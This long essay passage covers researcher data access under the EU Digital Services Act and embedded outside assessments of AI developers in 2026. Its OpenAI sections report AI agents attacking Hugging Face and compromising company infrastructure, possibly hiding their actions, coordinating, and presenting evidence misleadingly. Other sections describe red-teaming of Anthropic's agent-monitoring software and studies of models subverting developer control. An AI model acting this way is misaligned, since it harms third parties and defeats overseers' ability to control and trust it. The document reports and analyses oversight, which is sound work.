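Twitter's later conduct shows that a company's support for privacy tools may mean little. Elon Musk bought Twitter a month after it backed the Christchurch Call project. OpenMined lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, although Beers and Toner also mention a collaboration with Twitter. In 2023 Twitter, soon to be renamed X, withdrew the free interface through which academics had collected public posts. The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on public pages (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Facebook had offered CrowdTangle to some of Social Science One's researchers while they waited for the promised data.

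Most of this information was already public, so privacy is a weak explanation for withdrawing access to it, and better cryptography would not have kept either tool open. X kept selling similar access for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that data on sale to any paying customer can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers.

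### What the law requires

European Union law limits companies' power to decide whether researchers get their data. The Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from them. Eligible researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public. For internal data, researchers first apply to a national regulator, which checks both them and their project. The European Commission set out the detailed rules for internal data in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which it announced in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

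Platforms that break the Act risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Commission first used this power in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and forbidden them to gather public data independently.

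In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised free access, faster decisions and an outside audit, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X also promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting public posts from the website). A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying what X had to do. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

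Other cases have moved slowly. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta settled part of its case on 30 November 2026, but its commitments concern users' reports and appeals, and the European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, doesn't mention researchers. Researchers had submitted 49 applications for access to internal data by 19 May 2026, and regulators were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

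A legal right to data also doesn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the research interfaces that Meta and TikTok built to comply with the Act. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they ran fake accounts, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok showed them, and then requested the same posts through the interfaces. Meta's interface left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

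The interfaces also removed information about the posts that remained. TikTok sends a user's browser 186 items of data about a post but gives researchers only 32. Many of the missing items show what the platform itself did, such as whether it had labelled a post or reduced its reach, so researchers could learn much less about the platform's behaviour than about its users'. Bekavac and Palmieri found these gaps as Giglietto found Facebook's error, by comparing the company's data with data from another source. X's promise about scraping may therefore be worth more than its promise of a better interface, provided that X doesn't block scrapers by technical means.

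### Tools, permission and power

Optimists can fairly claim the URLs dataset as a success. Facebook had good reason to be cautious after Cambridge Analytica. The project stalled for well over a year, then produced its main dataset once the partners settled on differential privacy. Without that method, Facebook might have released only the light version, or nothing. More than 100 researchers got data they could not have collected themselves. The sceptical view that privacy was only a pretext doesn't explain why Facebook released the data once it had a safer way to do so.

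But the privacy-enhancing tools had much less influence over access as a whole. In each of the following cases, access depended on who had the power to refuse it. The pilots gave four researchers temporary access to two platforms, whereas single decisions by Twitter and Meta closed tools that academics had relied on for years. X agreed to restore free access only after a regulator had fined it.

The law may need the tools more when researchers ask for internal data, which can reveal both personal information and trade secrets. Article 40 lets a platform object to a request that would expose confidential information, but the platform must then suggest another way to provide the data. Remote queries like those LinkedIn allowed would be an obvious alternative. OpenMined makes a similar point in the title of an article, "Europe Has the Right — Now It Needs the Mechanism". With remote queries,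 a regulator could approve the questions and set the privacy budget, both of which the companies controlled in the pilots.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the Act's list of very large services. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that the Commission classified it as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI systems. OpenAI is therefore subject to the same article that X broke. Researchers can use the article to study risks to the public, but it was written for platforms and has no specific provision for access to a model's weights or training.

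## Whether secrecy holds back outside oversight of AI companies

Social media researchers usually got data only when a company agreed to supply it. In 2026 two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside assessors into their offices to study non-public systems and records. The arrangements relied on contracts and site visits, not cryptography. This supports sceptics who think secrecy was never the main obstacle to oversight, because the developers gave access without a new way to protect their secrets. But secrecy limited what the assessors could tell the public.

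In March, an employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities and describes it as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

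### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sixteen days after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation.

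The agreement let the investigators ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. OpenAI also set the period under study, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date.

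Within these limits, the investigators had extensive access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself while working. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the material.

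The investigators could also check whether the data were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided a much larger one. To test the larger set, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The researchers who used Facebook's faulty dataset had no such check. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not have revealed activity missing from both.

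Returning to the office helped in smaller ways too. The investigators had thought one recurring term referred to a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had been limited to submitting approved queries and reading totals, they might never have noticed the mistake.

Some of the remaining limits had little to do with secrecy. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had presented some evidence misleadingly. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

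Secrecy mattered more when METR published its findings. OpenAI allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A rival could train a model on such reasoning, although 100 short passages would make a very small training set. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

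METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust METR about this, but without METR they would have had to trust OpenAI, the company under investigation.

METR also admits to a pressure that redaction rules don't address. Its staff knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Bak-Coleman had illustrated this pressure only with invented characters, and METR's admission shows that real evaluators feel it.

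### From the September promises to the November pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

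Apollo Research is sending six people, the largest team whose size is public, to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

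Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will be able to read raw reasoning and use at least one model that OpenAI keeps internal. They can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of the team.

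Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the arrangement looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The pilots quickly drew complaints that they fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the program much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That narrow scope might keep Apollo from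 reaching a firm conclusion about the models' behaviour.

OpenAI can reply that these are pilots, that no law required them, and that it and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But six people bound by confidentiality agreements were already going to work inside the company. If OpenAI narrowed their task for fear of leaks, it must have thought that each additional system they saw would add a lot of risk.

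### Who controls publication

OpenAI has relaxed its publication terms for outside assessors over the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from the company's contracts at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated the contract terms as confidential. The 2026 agreements give assessors more freedom, particularly to describe what they had to leave out.

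| Agreement | What OpenAI could keep out of print | What the assessor could say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Contract extracts, 2025 | Any research it had not approved in writing | Nothing without OpenAI's approval |
| METR and Redwood, July 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
| Apollo, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
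| Transluce, November 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule could stop a careless remark from appearing as fact, but it lets OpenAI delay or weaken an employee's account of a real problem.

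The public loses more from the ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. If Transluce found a similar fault in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

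Privacy-enhancing technologies could not easily resolve this. An enclave could hide the model's weights during a test, but competitors would still learn from the score alone how strong OpenAI's next product might be.

### What assessors ask for

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published six days after Altman's promise. The signatories include Narayanan, who wrote the sceptical essay on cryptography and privacy, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper on mutual privacy problems. So people who disagree about what cryptography can do may still agree on what evaluators need.

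The signatories want evaluators to have access like that of a developer's most privileged employees. The evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on their findings. The signatories also want each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements. They accept redactions only if these are temporary and protect important interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property. They want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

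Goodfire's arrangement shows why the rule about other business matters. An evaluator that sells services to a developer, or might sell itself to one, has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and encryption would not remove that reason.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access achieves little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore their findings. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. Checking specific claims would suit privacy tools better than an open-ended search, since both sides could agree in advance on what evidence would count. But an overseer would still need to ask about dangers that the developer's claims did not cover.

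Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough one. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Privacy tools would be most useful towards the top of this scale. For example, a cryptographic commitment could stop a developer from altering its logs after learning what the auditors suspected. The auditors would still need a way to find records the developer had left out.

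Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. Their answers show how much of the work lies outside the reach of privacy-enhancing technologies:

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What a privacy tool could add |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on those agents, and the models' alignment with their developers' intentions | Nothing towards choosing the subjects, though a developer might agree to include more |
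| How should they gather information? | Access to systems, staff and documents | Tests on hidden models and logs, but not interviews |
| How long should the work last? | Continuously | Automated checks between visits |
| When should it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Little, unless the developer has already set up the system |
| What terms should govern it? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Enforcement of some rules on access |
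| What should evaluators publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Proof that a published figure came from records the public can't see |
| Who should act on the findings? | A senior employee first, then the board, and eventually a government body for the gravest unresolved problems | Nothing |

Even where the last column lists something, a person has to use it well. For example, an automated check might report that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 200 conversations in a week. An evaluator would then want to know whether anyone read those conversations and what they did next. Finding out might take an afternoon of talking to staff.

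### What the accord and state laws require

Governments have begun to require some of this. The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

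State laws are binding but mostly require developers to disclose information themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives the largest developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

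Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework explaining how the developer uses outside assessors. Developers could no longer refuse an audit altogether. But because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor would still face some of the financial pressure that the open letter was meant to remove.

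A developer that fears leaks can decline a voluntary audit, but when the law requires one, the same fear is a reason to prefer a method that exposes less. Illinois could therefore create more demand for privacy tools than several years of voluntary pilots have.

### How far secrecy explains the limits

The sceptics can make a strong case from the events of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required its approval for publication, yet less than a year later three outsiders were reading its agents' raw reasoning. This access required no cryptographic breakthrough, and probably resulted more from an embarrassing attack on another company and the public attention that followed. Complaints about the November pilots were largely about their narrow scope and OpenAI's control over access. Better encryption would not have widened an assignment that OpenAI wanted to keep small.

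Charnock and colleagues support deep access, but they list the risk of intellectual property leaking as only one of three reasons for developers to hesitate over embedded assessments. The others are the staff time and the chance that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits.

But a developer that lets outsiders in may still have a strong fear of leaks. In the earlier example, a developer refused an outside check because it expected to lose 15, including 8 from leaks, and valued the goodwill at only 10. If a public incident raised the value of goodwill to 20, the developer would agree without any privacy tool, even though it feared leaks as much as before.

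The other developer in that example expected to lose 12 from unwelcome findings, for a total loss of 22. It would still refuse a full check if goodwill were worth 20, but it might accept a narrower one that was less likely to uncover anything. A tool that eliminated leaks would cut its total loss to 14, and it would then accept the full check. If goodwill were worth only 10, the tool would make no difference to this developer. A privacy tool that seems useless when developers face no public pressure may therefore become decisive when they do.

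Secrecy also had an effect at OpenAI, mainly by limiting what the public could see. METR had unredacted transcripts, while its readers got thirty quotations and some paraphrases. Most proposals for privacy-enhancing technologies aim to hide information from the overseer, but here the overseer already had the information and needed a way to convince everyone else.

Some of the same tools could help with this. OpenAI could have published a cryptographic commitment to the transcripts on the day it gave them to METR. If somebody later accused METR of a misleading paraphrase, a court could confirm that it was reading the same transcripts METR had received. OpenAI could also have proved simple facts about them in zero knowledge, such as how many contained a certain phrase. The public would still have to rely on an expert to judge whether an agent's reasoning was deceptive. But METR could have signed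 its verdict on each transcript, so that OpenAI could prove that the published totals matched the verdicts.

Site visits also do little to protect the evaluators' secrets. Transluce, for example, will run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models using devices that OpenAI provides. The double-blind pilots hid such tests from the developer, and an evaluator could run its most sensitive tests in an enclave even during a site visit.

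Embedding is also hard to expand. METR's visits involved one person at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, and Apollo is sending six. Evaluators on site may come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Each additional evaluator adds to this work and to the risk of a leak.

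Suppose each evaluator has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking something important, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten evaluators and about 39% with 100. A developer might accept the first risk but not the second, even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide. A hundred university researchers could instead submit tests to an enclave without seeing the weights, although their combined results could still reveal a lot.

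The AI Evaluator Forum letter also asks developers to give independent researchers other forms of access, because a few embedded teams can't meet every need for oversight. Remote tests could help provide that access and would let outsiders repeat some of an embedded team's measurements, but they would not replace the team. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who could test only OpenAI's released products, however securely, would not have examined the research model behind most of the attack.

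Contracts also work best when both sides answer to the same courts. OpenAI can sue an American evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator can complain publicly if OpenAI breaks its promises. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work in their leading laboratories, because a signed agreement would be of little use if an inspector took a model's secrets home.
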